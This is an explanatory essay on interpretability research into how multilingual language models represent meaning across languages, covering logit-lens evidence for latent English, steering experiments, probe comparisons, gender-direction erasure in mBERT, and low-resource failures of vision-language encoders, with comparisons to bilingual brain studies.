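- **English first**: the middle layers translate "fleur" into "flower", and the last layers translate "flower" into 花. Grammatical words should then pass through English as well as nouns and verbs. Ambiguities of English should also cause mistakes, for example when a model translates the French word for tree bark, which is quite different from the French word for a dog's bark.
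- **A neutral space tilted toward English**: all languages share a representation that lies nearer to English words than to others. A vector computed from text in any language should then work on text in the others, though perhaps not equally well.
- **A bias in the logit lens**: the middle layers don't favor English, but the output layer does when researchers apply it to hidden states it never normally receives. Measures that don't use the output layer should then find less English.

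The third explanation requires only a small bias. The logit lens converts scores into probabilities, which grow exponentially with the scores, so a token that scores three points higher than another is about twenty times as likely. English could therefore dominate the logit lens at layer 60 even if "flower" fitted the hidden state only slightly better than 花 did.

These explanations can also be true together. The tilt may be real and the logit lens may exaggerate it.

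### Models trained on other mixtures of languages

If English dominates the middle layers of Llama 2 only because it dominated the training data, models with other training data should have other latent languages. In *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) compared three models of 13 billion parameters: Llama 2; LLM-jp, which was trained on equal amounts of English and Japanese; and Swallow, which is Llama 2 trained further on 100 billion tokens, 90 percent of them Japanese. Because Japanese and Chinese share many characters, the researchers chose 166 concepts that the two languages write with different characters. Most of these words are several tokens long, so the researchers multiplied the logit lens probabilities of each word's tokens at each layer.

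Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, used ordinary text instead of word lists, taking 10,000 sentences from the English and Chinese Wikipedias. They estimated how likely each language was at each layer from the tokens that the logit lens favored. Their models included Baichuan-2, which was trained mainly on Chinese, and BLOOM, whose training data was relatively balanced across languages. Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025), in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, tested Aya-23 8B, which supports 23 languages, on 54 word-translation tasks in 13 languages.

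| Model | Training data | What the logit lens finds in the middle layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Nearly 90 percent English | English |
| Swallow | Llama 2's, then mostly Japanese | English and Japanese |
| LLM-jp | Half English, half Japanese | Japanese when the output is Japanese or Chinese, English when it is French |
| Baichuan-2 | Mostly Chinese | Chinese, even for English text |
| BLOOM | Relatively balanced | No clear language, mostly symbols |
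| Aya-23 8B | Multilingual, not public | English, with other languages alongside it |

A model's latent language doesn't depend only on each language's share of the training data. Only about 4 percent of the tokens Swallow was trained on, including Llama 2's original training, were Japanese, but Japanese became clearly visible in its middle layers, perhaps because the Japanese text came last. In LLM-jp, the latent language depended on the output language, with English appearing before French output and Japanese before Chinese output. Zhong and colleagues conclude that a model uses whichever of its dominant languages is closer to the target. Swallow was an exception when translating between French and Chinese, because Japanese was more probable before French output than before Chinese output.

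Aya-23 is also less neutral than its training suggests. When it translated from English into Chinese, Japanese words appeared in layers 20 to 27. Trinley and colleagues take this as evidence that the model draws on related languages. But English remained significantly more probable than the other languages. The output language also influenced the middle layers more than the input language did, with significant effects on 12 of the 13 languages, compared with 7 for the input language.

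BLOOM is the most informative case because it evidently shares meaning across languages without a pivot language. Wu and colleagues ran 5,260 English sentences and their Chinese translations through it and compared the hidden states of the last tokens. In the middle layers, a sentence was closer to its translation than to unrelated sentences, as in the Llama models and Baichuan-2. BLOOM's middle layers therefore represent similar meanings similarly, even though the logit lens cannot decode them into any language.

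Evidence from models trained on other language mixtures rules out the idea that English is inherently suited to be a pivot, but it doesn't show which of the three explanations is right. A model trained mostly on Chinese might translate into Chinese first, have a language-neutral space tilted toward Chinese, or have an output layer biased toward Chinese tokens, since training shapes the output layer as well as the hidden states.

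Zhong and colleagues also looked for effects on the content of answers. They asked in Japanese which month the Japanese school year begins, which is April. In Llama 2's middle layers, the most likely answer was September, when American schools start, and April became the most likely only in the later layers. LLM-jp didn't show September as an intermediate answer. This may be an American bias that comes with an English latent language, but it's a single example. A model might also start from the most common answer to a question about school years and correct it after processing the word "Japan", which could happen in English too. Asking the same question in English would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

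### A model that reasons in Japanese

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and most do so in English, whatever the language of the question. The language of this visible text isn't the latent language, but the two may have a common cause. Jinnai (2026), in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, used reinforcement learning to reward Qwen-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, for reasoning in Japanese. After 15,000 training steps, only 6 of 192 reasoning texts contained any Japanese. Qwen-3-Swallow, a version of the same model further trained on Japanese text, reasoned entirely in Japanese within a few hundred steps.

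Jinnai then applied the logit lens to the first token of the reasoning and sorted the tokens it favored into English and non-English. On science questions in English, Qwen-3 shifted to English at an earlier layer than Qwen-3-Swallow and the Japanese-reasoning model. The last two had similar curves until the final layers, where Qwen-3-Swallow turned to English and the Japanese-reasoning model didn't. He concludes that the change is more than superficial. His curves suggest that further training on Japanese text changed the middle layers, while the reinforcement learning mainly changed the final choice of language.

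Jinnai cautions that the logit lens results are suggestive and don't establish causation. They also can't separate Japanese from Chinese, which share many characters. When he inspected the tokens by hand, many of those in Qwen-3 and Qwen-3-Swallow were Chinese, so the "non-English" results may partly reflect the Chinese text in Qwen's original training. Reasoning in Japanese also didn't make the model better at questions about Japanese culture. It scored lower than Qwen-3-Swallow on all three tests of moral and cultural judgment, and Jinnai attributes this to training mostly on mathematics and code.

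### Which words go through English?

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, examined longer texts in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. They had four models write 720 sentences each and applied the logit lens to the hidden states to check whether each word's English equivalent appeared. As Llama 3.1 70B wrote a French sentence about a boat on a lake, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in English before the model wrote "eau", "lac" and "soleil". The grammatical words "du" and "le" did not appear in English first. In a Dutch example, "growing" appeared several tokens before the model wrote the verb "kweken" ("to grow"), which suggests that the model may plan some words ahead in English.

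When the models wrote Mandarin, 71 percent of the words passed through English in Gemma 2 27B, 69 percent in Mixtral 8x22B, 55 percent in Llama 3.1 70B and 41 percent in Aya-23 35B. The share was generally lower in models trained on more languages. Nouns and verbs passed through English much more often than grammatical words, most clearly in Llama and Aya.

That contrast is evidence against the English-first explanation, in which every word passes through English. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because grammatical words often have no single English equivalent. French "du" can mean "of the" or "some", or have no English counterpart at all, so a search for its English equivalent will tend to miss it. Schut and colleagues also can't tell whether a word spelled the same in both languages, such as "water" in Dutch, has gone through English, and they mark these words separately in their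 results.

### Steering with English vectors

Two studies used steering to test whether English has a causal role in what a model writes. Wu and colleagues took the hidden states of "Good" and "Bad" at a middle layer of Llama 3 and added the difference between them at the beginning of Spanish and Chinese texts, which the model then continued. They did the same with the Spanish and Chinese words for good and bad. The English vector changed the sentiment of the continuation about as effectively as the vector from the text's own language. Steering barely affected the continuations' relevance to the text, changing a score of about 0.86 by at most 0.02.

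"The Semantic Hub Hypothesis" describes the shared space as a "semantic hub", after a theory that the brain has a central store of meaning connected to separate areas for sight, sound and other senses. The hub also extends to code and images. After a comma in a Python list, the middle layers of Llama 2 favored the English word "and", and in an image model the hidden states for a patch of plain color were often closest to the English name of the color. The English words are therefore unlikely to come from a translation step, since an image contains no sentence to translate. Even without translation, words that describe the content in the language the model knows best would lie near the hidden state.

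Schut and colleagues concluded from a similar experiment that the model's internal space isn't fully language-neutral. They computed topic vectors for 72 words, such as "animal", from sentences in five languages, and added them to the model's activations while it wrote in a given language. A trial counted as a success if the text contained the word and didn't become repetitive or incoherent. English vectors worked best, even better than vectors from the language the model was writing in. The researchers argue that in a truly universal space, every language's vectors would work equally well.

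But English vectors might steer best even in a neutral space. A topic vector is the average hidden state of sentences about the topic minus the average for other sentences in the same language. In the additive model, this subtraction cancels the language vector and leaves the concept plus the interaction. A model trained on far more English will probably represent an English sentence about animals more precisely, so the English vector will contain less error.

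Neither experiment can show whether the model uses a neutral space tilted toward English or translates into English first. If Llama 3 turned "bueno" into "good" by the middle layers, the vectors from the Spanish and English words would be almost the same, and both would steer the model equally well. A sharper test would use words from other languages that share one English translation, such as the words for a dog's bark and a tree's bark, to see whether the middle layers confuse them.

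Schut and colleagues also mixed hidden states from two languages. If "The capital of Canada is" and its Dutch translation differ only by a language vector, then for any α between 0 and 1

α·h(Dutch) + (1 − α)·h(English) = Ottawa + α·Dutch + (1 − α)·English

and the model should still give the right capital whatever the mixture. It generally did, with an accuracy between those of the two languages, while the language of the answer changed. The models tended to answer in English. The result agrees with Dumas and colleagues' averages over five languages, though it is an easier test. The languages were English, German, Dutch and French, which are related and use the same alphabet, and many capitals, including Ottawa, have the same name in all of them.

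### Three probes and the same hidden states

Wendler and colleagues decided against using a tuned lens, a version of the logit lens that first passes each layer's hidden state through a linear map trained to reproduce the model's final prediction. They were concerned that a map trained to produce the final Chinese word might remove any English present in earlier layers. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* tests whether the choice of probe matters by applying several probes to the same hidden states. It covers up to 12 models and 27 languages. The models range from GPT-2 to Apertus 8B, a recent open model that had the highest scores on a multilingual exam.

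| Probe | What it compares the hidden state with | Likely bias | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | The output-word vectors | Languages with strong tokens, usually English | The most English |
| Tuned lens | The output-word vectors, after a trained correction | The language of the final output | Mostly the language of the task |
| Gaussian probe | Clouds of hidden states from text in each language | The language of the input | More of the prompt's language, less English |

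The Gaussian probe describes each language's hidden states at each layer by their average and spread, estimated from at most 100 sentences per language. It then calculates the probability that a new hidden state came from each language's distribution. It does not use the output layer, so it can test whether the English phase depends on that layer. I partly inferred the biases in the third column from how each probe works, but the researchers do attribute the logit lens's English to the output layer and warn that the tuned lens may pull its estimates toward the final language.

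The first tests were word tasks like those in the Llama 2 study, where the right answer is known in every language. Llama 2 still gave English words a high probability in translations that involved no English. The effect was weaker in Aya-23 8B and weaker still in Apertus, where the probability of words in the target language also rose earlier.

Ordinary text has no list of right answers, so the researchers took hidden states from the middle of exam questions in ten languages other than English, had the model write short continuations from them through the output layer, and automatically identified the language of each continuation. The plain logit lens found substantially more English than in the word tasks. The Gaussian probe assigned much more probability to the question's own language, particularly between halfway and three quarters of the way through the network. The two methods disagreed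 most on models of middling multilingual ability, such as Llama 3.1 8B, where the logit lens still found a lot of English but the Gaussian probe already favored the question's language. For Apertus, both found little English.

The Gaussian probe didn't always point to the question's language. In Aya-23 8B, it showed a strong but temporary shift toward English, and in Llama 2 it showed a mix of shifts toward English and other languages. In Apertus, it often pointed to a language that was neither English nor the question's. In OLMo-2 7B, a model trained mainly on English, a single language dominated at almost every layer, which suggests that the model keeps its languages apart throughout. Martins and Dunn similarly found that sentences group by language at every layer of a small Llama.

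### What changes the estimates

The estimates changed during training, but differently for each probe. The researchers examined OLMo-2 and Apertus at ten stages of training, between 210 billion and about 4 trillion tokens. In OLMo-2, the Gaussian probe showed clearly separated languages from the first stage, while the decoded language became definite only over the first 20 to 30 percent of training. In Apertus, both probes changed abruptly between 20 and 40 percent. Most of the change was in the late layers, and the two probes seldom gave the same dominant language at any stage.

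Instruction tuning and the subject of the exam questions made little difference. The researchers had expected instruction tuning to move the models toward English, because instruction data is often less multilingual than the original training data. Increasing the number of candidate languages from 9 to 21 predictably spread the probability more thinly.

These results weaken the claim that a multilingual model works in English, because the amount of English found depends heavily on the probe. The tilt toward English may still be real, since the Gaussian probe also found moves toward English in Aya-23 and Llama 2 without using the output layer. That probe is itself biased toward the input language. Researchers fit it to the hidden states of text in each language, so a state that still carries traces of its input will look like the input language even if the model is already working with something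 closer to English. Nobody can directly observe the latent language, so the probes can't be checked against a correct answer. The study also made no interventions and mostly covered models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

Patching provides causal evidence that doesn't depend on any of these probes. Qian and Scherrer found that models from 2024 to 2026 switch to English just before the content arrives. This suggests that English is still a default for the output language, but it isn't evidence that the concepts themselves are English.

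### A shared concept that lies nearer to English

The additive model can accommodate a tilt toward English. It places the shared form of a concept at the mean plus the concept vector. If there is no interaction, the distance from that point to each language's word is the length of that language's vector. The language vectors must sum to zero but can differ in length, so English words are nearest to the shared form if the English vector is the shortest.

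Suppose the toy example has three languages, and the third number is 1 for English, 2 for French and −3 for Chinese. The shared form of "dog" is (2, 0, 0), and the English, French and Chinese words for "dog" are at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from it. The interaction is still zero and every shift vector still translates exactly, so a model can tilt toward English while separating language from meaning perfectly.

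The example also shows why probes can disagree. If the output-word vectors are the same as these hidden states, the dot product of the state (2, 0, 0) with each of the three dog words is 4. A probe based on distance would classify the state as English, while the logit lens would give the three words equal probability. If only the output-word vector for English "dog" changes, to (2.2, 0, 1), its score rises to 4.4, and it gets 43 percent of the probability among the three words, while the others get 29 percent each. If all the scores were ten times larger, English would get 96 percent, and the logit lens would make the model look almost entirely English even though no hidden state had changed.

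A different kind of bias toward English would make the additive model less accurate. If hidden states for "dog" and "cat" were further apart in English than in French or Chinese, because the language model makes finer distinctions in its strongest language, the effect of the concept would depend on the language. The additive model leaves out this kind of interaction. The success of English topic vectors could be a sign of it.

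A short English vector would also fit Harrasse and colleagues' suggestion that a dominant language needs less explicit marking. If the shared form of a concept is close to English, a model needs to add little to express it in English.

However, the length of a language vector depends on which languages are in the table. If Japanese and Korean joined the toy example at the same position as Chinese, the mean would move to −1.2. English words would then be 2.2 from the shared form and Chinese words only 1.8, so the tilt would appear to be toward Chinese even though no word had moved.

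## Where does the separation break down?

A bias toward English does not undermine the additive model as long as the interaction between language and meaning is small. In the NLLB-200 encoder, that interaction accounts for about 30% of the variation. Part of it arises because languages divide up meaning differently, and more training should not remove that part. The rest comes from rare words, sparse training data or how researchers built the word list.

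A few signs help distinguish a real interaction between language and meaning from errors caused by weak training. A real interaction follows a pattern predictable from the languages themselves and affects related words in similar ways. Errors from weak training affect words of every kind, and they grow as a language's share of the training data shrinks.

### Words that don't match across languages

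Pronouns and pointing words such as "this" agreed least across languages in NLLB-200. Mathewson attributes this to grammar, since languages differ in whether "we" includes the listener, whether a pronoun marks gender or respect, and how "this" and "that" divide up space. Concrete nouns split into fewer tokens matched better across languages, and pronouns are among the words with the fewest tokens, so tokenization doesn't explain their low scores. The words were tested in a sentence that makes no sense in English with a pronoun ("I saw a we near the river"), but the concepts ranked in nearly the same order when the encoder processed each word alone (rank correlation 0.87), so the sentence isn't the cause either.

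The interactions of "I" and "we" also resembled each other, with a cosine similarity of 0.34 in the English sentence, against about zero for unrelated pairs. Spelling may contribute, since Chinese writes "we" as the character for "I" plus a second one, but "eat" and "drink" scored 0.21, and many languages have unrelated words for those. Pronouns are therefore good evidence of a real interaction, though the word list adds to the measured effect, because when a language has two words for "we", one has to be chosen arbitrarily to match the single English entry.

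Mathewson attributes the low scores of "bark", "lie" and "fly" to their double meanings in English, and that of "louse" to its rarity in web text. But a double meaning in English alone could barely lower a concept's score, which averages over 9,045 pairs of languages, only 134 of which include English. For Mathewson's explanation to hold, the ambiguity must have affected other languages too, for instance if some entries on the list translate the wrong sense. Low scores caused by such mistranslations would not be evidence about how the encoder stores meaning.

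A language that uses one word for two concepts creates an interaction that no training can remove, at least when the word appears alone. The two cells of the table then hold the same hidden state, so

interaction(a, l) − interaction(b, l) = concept(b) − concept(a)

and the interactions have to make up the whole distance between the concepts. Suppose that French in the original toy example had one word for both animals, at (1, 1, −1). The interaction would then be as large as the concept part, with each a quarter of the variation. The shift vector from English to French is still (0, 0, −2), and it takes both "dog" and "cat" to points whose nearest French word is the right one, because there is only one. In the other direction, the French word lands at (1, 1, 1), exactly halfway between "dog" and "cat". Merged meanings therefore damage translation out of the language that merges them and can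 leave translation into it intact.

In practice the damage is smaller, because the concepts that languages often merge are already similar. In NLLB-200, the average similarity of a pair of concepts rises with the number of language families that merge it, from 0.30 for one family to 0.44 for at least five. Most of this comes from the shared concept vectors, since it persists in languages that have separate words for the two concepts. By the equation above, the closer two concept vectors are, the less interaction a language needs to merge them.

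Concepts with no equivalent in other languages are harder to study, because the additive model needs a table with every cell filled. "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of solitude in a forest, has a word in German but not in most other languages. Subtracting the German average from its hidden state leaves the sum of a concept part and an interaction, which can't be separated with only one language. Studies that choose words with translations in every language leave out such cases, so they probably understate the interaction. Dumas and colleagues acknowledge that concepts and languages may be entangled in ways their simple nouns didn't reveal. Their definition experiment could be adapted to test this by patching the hidden state of "Waldeinsamkeit" into an English prompt that asks for a definition, then comparing the result with the definition the model writes in German. If the English definition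 mentioned the forest but left out the solitude, that would suggest that part of the meaning is available only in German.

### A gender classifier transfers, but gender removal doesn't

A model can represent a property similarly enough across languages for a classifier to recognize it in all of them, even though parts of the representation differ between languages. Gonen, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022) demonstrated this with mBERT in *Analyzing Gender Representation in Multilingual Models*. They used short online biographies in English, French and Spanish, labelled by the subject's gender, and averaged the last hidden states of all the tokens in each biography.

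A linear gender classifier trained on one language worked almost as well on the others. On English biographies, the English classifier was right 99.3 percent of the time, the French one 98.1 percent and the Spanish one 97.3 percent. The researchers then tried to remove gender with the same repeated deletion as the 2020 study of language in mBERT, this time for 100 rounds. They did this separately for each language and applied each set of deletions to all three. The table gives the percentage of biographies for which a classifier trained in the biography's own language still identified the gender.

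| Biographies | Always guessing the commoner gender | No deletion | English directions deleted | French directions deleted | Spanish directions deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 53.7 | 99.3 | 53.7 | 97.6 | 98.1 |
| French | 71.5 | 97.8 | 95.1 | 71.4 | 94.9 |
| Spanish | 72.6 | 85.7 | 82.8 | 82.6 | 72.5 |

Deleting one language's directions reduced the classifier's accuracy in that language to the level of guessing and had little effect in the others. The largest relative loss in another language was in Spanish, where deleting the French directions removed about a quarter of the classifier's advantage over guessing.

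A small example with three-number hidden states shows how both results can hold at once:

| | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| Biography of a woman | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) |
| Biography of a man | (−1, −1, 0) | (−1, 0, −1) |

The first number marks gender in both languages, the second only in English and the third only in French. An English classifier adds the first two numbers and checks the sign, which also gives the right answer for both French biographies. Deleting the direction it uses moves both English biographies to (0, 0, 0), making them identical. The French ones move to (0.5, −0.5, 1) and (−0.5, 0.5, −1), which are still easy to tell apart. A classifier can transfer between languages using one good shared direction, but removing gender requires deleting every useful direction. The interaction is a quarter of the variation in this example, less than in NLLB-200, yet the removal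 fails completely for French.

The directions in mBERT are consistent with this. The cosine similarity between the English and French classifiers was 0.78 in the first round, 0.60 in the second and 0.45 in the third. Over all pairs of English and French directions, the average absolute similarity was 0.037, slightly above the 0.029 expected of random directions in mBERT's 768-dimensional space. Gonen and colleagues conclude that the languages share the most important directions and that each has weaker ones of its own. In a further test, they kept only the English gender directions in the representations of the English biographies, then deleted the French ones. This removed more of the variation than deleting the same number of random directions, but much of it remained.

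The weaker directions are probably not just noise, since directions found on the training biographies also removed gender from other biographies in the same language. They could plausibly reflect a real difference between the languages, because French and Spanish mark a person's gender on many adjectives and job titles, while English relies mainly on names, pronouns and a few nouns. But the three collections also cover different people, with a different mix of professions, and none is a translation of another, so some of the language-specific directions may reflect who appears in the biographies. Comparing translations of the same biographies would separate the two explanations.

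The result matters for reducing bias because developers would like to remove gender information from a model using English data and have the change carry over to languages with little data of their own. The iterative method did not achieve this in mBERT. The 2022 study covers only one encoder and three related languages, so it is a reason for caution about the method, but it did not test today's text generators.

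### When a model knows a fact in only one language

A model may answer a question correctly in English and wrongly in Swahili. The additive model gives a way to think about what has gone wrong. Let q be the part of the hidden state that represents the question, and c(a) the concept part of the output-word vector for a possible answer a. Among the words of one language, the ranking of the answers depends on

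c(a) · (mean + q) + c(a) · language(l)

The first term is the same in every language. The second depends on the answer and the language but not on the question. If the language vector is perpendicular to the differences between answers, the second term adds the same amount to every answer, so the model ranks the answers the same way in every language. In that case, a fact the model gets right in only one language is evidence of an interaction, either in how the model represents the question or in its output words.

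If the language vector isn't perpendicular to the answers, it favours some of them whatever the question is. This is a realistic possibility, since the strongest language head for Swahili in Gemma 3 4B favours the tokens for Tanzania and Kenya. A model with this bias would tend to give East African answers to Swahili questions on any subject, even without an interaction. Repeated errors toward the same few answers would therefore point to a bias in the language vector, while errors that depend on the question would point to an interaction. If the model is merely bad at Swahili, its errors should be scattered and affect easy and hard subjects alike.

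In the patching experiments by Fierro and colleagues, the language-specific step was extracting the answer, so facts are more likely to get lost in the later layers, although facts that the model gets wrong could fail earlier. *Paths Not Taken* covers wrong answers as well as correct ones. Its translation vector corrected some of the wrong answers in every language, so those errors are a weakness in using shared knowledge, and the facts themselves don't seem to be tied to one language.

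A design from research on people could separate a real interaction from general weakness in a language. In *Language and culture modulate online semantic processing*, Ellis, Kuipers and colleagues (2015) recorded the electrical brain responses of fluent Welsh–English bilinguals as they read true statements. Statements about Wales took significantly less effort to process in Welsh than in English, while statements with no connection to Welsh culture took about the same effort in both. A reader who was simply better at Welsh would have found both kinds of statement easier in Welsh. Because the advantage appeared only for one combination of language and subject, it is an interaction in the same sense as in the additive model.

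Researchers could give a language model the same four combinations. Jinnai's Japanese-reasoning model was trained mostly on mathematics and code, so it had little opportunity to develop such an advantage.

### Low-resource languages and the limits of erasure

Vision-language encoders turn pictures and captions into vectors in a common space, so a search can match a picture with the nearest caption. Han, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?*, tested two recent encoders, MetaCLIP-2 and SigLIP-2, on 1,000 pictures with captions in eleven languages. In six high-resource languages, MetaCLIP-2 ranked the right caption first for an average of 78.1 percent of the pictures. In Bengali, Filipino, Hindi, Swahili and Telugu, which are rare in the web data used to train such models, the average was 44.1 percent. SigLIP-2 averaged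 63.3 percent in the high-resource languages and 21.7 percent in the other five.

Two observations suggested that language information in the caption vectors was lowering scores. A linear classifier identified the language of a caption from its vector more than 99 percent of the time. Averaging the vectors of a picture's captions across the six high-resource languages also raised MetaCLIP-2's score from 78.1 to 95.5 percent. If averaging helps because the language parts cancel, erasing those parts should help as well.

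They tested this with LEACE, a method that calculates the smallest change to a set of vectors after which no linear classifier can do better than guessing. They also tried the iterative method from the gender study, with up to 128 directions, and two interventions inside the encoder. These are the scores for the five low-resource languages:

| Intervention | MetaCLIP-2 | SigLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1 | 21.7 |
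| Erasing the language from the caption vectors | 43.0 | 21.6 |
| Erasing 12 random directions | 43.6 | 21.8 |
| Retraining the first layers of the text encoder | 53.7 | 38.8 |
| Copying in a hidden state from the English caption | 73.4 | 66.6 |

Erasure removed the language information that a linear classifier could use but brought no gain. The iterative method changed the scores by at most 1.5 points. Han and colleagues conclude that the readable language direction is a symptom of the problem, not its cause.

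The additive model predicts the same result, because shifting a word into another language favours all words in that language equally, including its translation. All 1,000 candidate captions for a picture are in one language, so erasing the language vector lowers every score by the same amount and doesn't change the ranking, apart from small effects when the model rescales the vectors to equal length. The harm to Swahili retrieval must therefore come from the interaction between language and meaning, which moves individual captions away from where their meaning should put them.

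Averaging across the six languages makes their unrelated errors partly cancel, which would explain why it helps where erasure doesn't. But the gain probably also comes from combining six descriptions of the picture, since people wrote the captions in each language separately instead of translating them. These captions clearly differ in how informative they are, because MetaCLIP-2 scored 84.4 percent in French and only 69.4 percent in English, its developers' own language. The study doesn't show how much of the gain each explanation accounts for.

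The encoder computes a caption's vector from the hidden state at the end of the caption. To find where the errors arise, Han and colleagues replaced this state, three layers before the output, with the state from the English caption for the same picture. This patch raised the Swahili score from 22.1 to 69.1 percent, almost the same as the English score. Patching from French raised it to 78.7 percent, and patching in the average over six high-resource languages to 88.0 percent. A state from an unrelated English caption ruined the results, so the patch has to supply the right content as well as the right kind of vector.

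The patched encoder is largely scoring the English or French caption. The experiment shows that the last three layers work properly when they get a good hidden state, so the damage happens earlier, but it doesn't repair the model's reading of Swahili. The same patch after the first three or four layers changed the low-resource average by 1.4 points in MetaCLIP-2 and −0.1 in SigLIP-2, presumably because the hidden state at the end of the caption did not yet represent the caption's content. Retraining those first layers on translated captions, which affects every token, raised the averages by 9.6 and 17.1 points, so more training helps in at least this part of the network.

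The evidence points mostly to weak training. The rarer a language was in a large web collection, the further its hidden states were from those of English after the first few layers, with rank correlations of −0.88 and −0.64 in the two encoders. But these correlations cover only ten languages, and rare languages also tend to have poorer text and words split into more tokens. The number of tokens can't be the whole explanation, because SigLIP-2 scored just 33.7 percent in German, which needs 1.31 times as many tokens as English, and retraining with the same tokenizer raised that score by 10 points. Han and colleagues don't claim to know the original cause. They tested only linear erasure conclusively, so non-linear traces of language could still matter.

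Measurements on NLLB-200 also suggest that low-resource languages are noisier, and they allow a rough estimate of how much. Mathewson took the difference between two related words in each language, such as "man" and "woman", and compared its direction with the average difference over all 135 languages. The language vector cancels in this difference, so any deviation from the average comes from the interaction. The cosine similarity averaged 0.89 for 40 high-resource languages and 0.80 for the other 95. If the deviations are at right angles to the average difference, a cosine of S means that their squared length is 1/S² − 1 times that of the average difference. This ratio is about 0.26 for high-resource languages and 0.56 for the rest, so by this measure the interaction is more than twice as large in low-resource languages.

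The 95 low-resource languages are the majority, so if they all differed from the high-resource languages in the same way, the average would lie near them and the high-resource languages would look like the exceptions. Instead, the low-resource languages look like the exceptions, so their deviations must point in many different directions, as errors from weak training would.

### Shift or rotation: a comparison with bilingual brains

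The term "interaction" covers different kinds of change that a language can make. In the extreme case, the whole pattern of meanings rotates without changing shape. Suppose English dog is at (2, 0) and English cat at (0, 2), while Spanish dog is at (0, 2) and Spanish cat at (−2, 0). A quarter turn takes each English word exactly to its translation. The shift vector, (−2, 0), moves each English word to a point equally far from the two Spanish words, so it translates no better than chance. In this example, concept, language and interaction each account for a third of the variation. An interaction as large as NLLB-200's could therefore be pure noise or an exact rotation, and we can't tell which from its size alone.

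Mathewson compares his model with a study of bilingual people that bears on this question. Chinese–English bilinguals read the same stories in both languages, for several hours in each, while a scanner recorded changes in blood flow in small volumes of the brain (voxels). Chen (2024), in *Modeling the Structure of the Human Semantic System*, analyzed the recordings with what neuroscientists call an encoding model, and the work appeared in a journal in 2026. The model describes each word by a vector x of numbers that capture its meaning, and predicts a voxel's response from a weighted sum of them. The weights w are the voxel's tuning, which records the meanings it responds to most. Chen fitted them separately for each language l, so in general

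response = w(l) · x + b(l)

A language vector corresponds to a change in b, which raises or lowers the response to every word by the same amount. A change in w affects some words more than others, so it is an interaction. (Chen calls such changes "semantic tuning shifts", but they aren't shifts in the sense of a shift vector.)

The tuning was largely the same in the two languages, with smaller, systematic changes in how the brain represented different categories of concept. Mathewson sees a parallel with the NLLB-200 encoder, in which related words also deviate together. Both have a large shared part and an interaction organized by meaning. The comparison doesn't extend to size, because the share of three tenths describes 101 words in an encoder whose hidden states researchers can read exactly, while a voxel gives a slow, noisy signal averaged over many neurons.

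The tuning changes could also depend partly on the method. If the vectors x describe a Chinese word less accurately than its English equivalent, the fitted weights will differ even if the brain treats the two words alike. Chen repeated the main analyses with word vectors from mBERT, which is a useful check on the choice of vectors, but mBERT's hidden states also have language-specific parts. *Bilingual language processing relies on shared semantic representations* (2026), a summary from Gallant Lab, the Berkeley laboratory where Chen did the work, also describes meaning as largely shared, with finer differences imposed by each language.

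In recordings from single neurons, the relationship between languages looks more like a rotation. *Shared neural geometries for bilingual semantic representations* (2026) examined neurons in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, in a small group of people equally fluent in English and Spanish. Its preprint reports some apparent "translation neurons", which respond similarly to equivalent words such as "tierra" and "earth". But according to Baylor College of Medicine's *scientists discover how the brain represents meaning across different languages*, the broader similarity is in how words are arranged relative to each other. Words like "cat" and "dog" have similar relative positions in both languages, but meaning is read out along different axes in each language.

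If that description is right, the two languages in these neurons share an arrangement but not coordinates, like two models trained separately. Llama 2 differs because it passed the averaging test of Dumas and colleagues, which requires shared coordinates. The neural evidence is still limited to one pair of languages with many related words, and Rice University's *How do bilingual brains navigate between languages?* cautions that other languages and larger groups remain to be studied.
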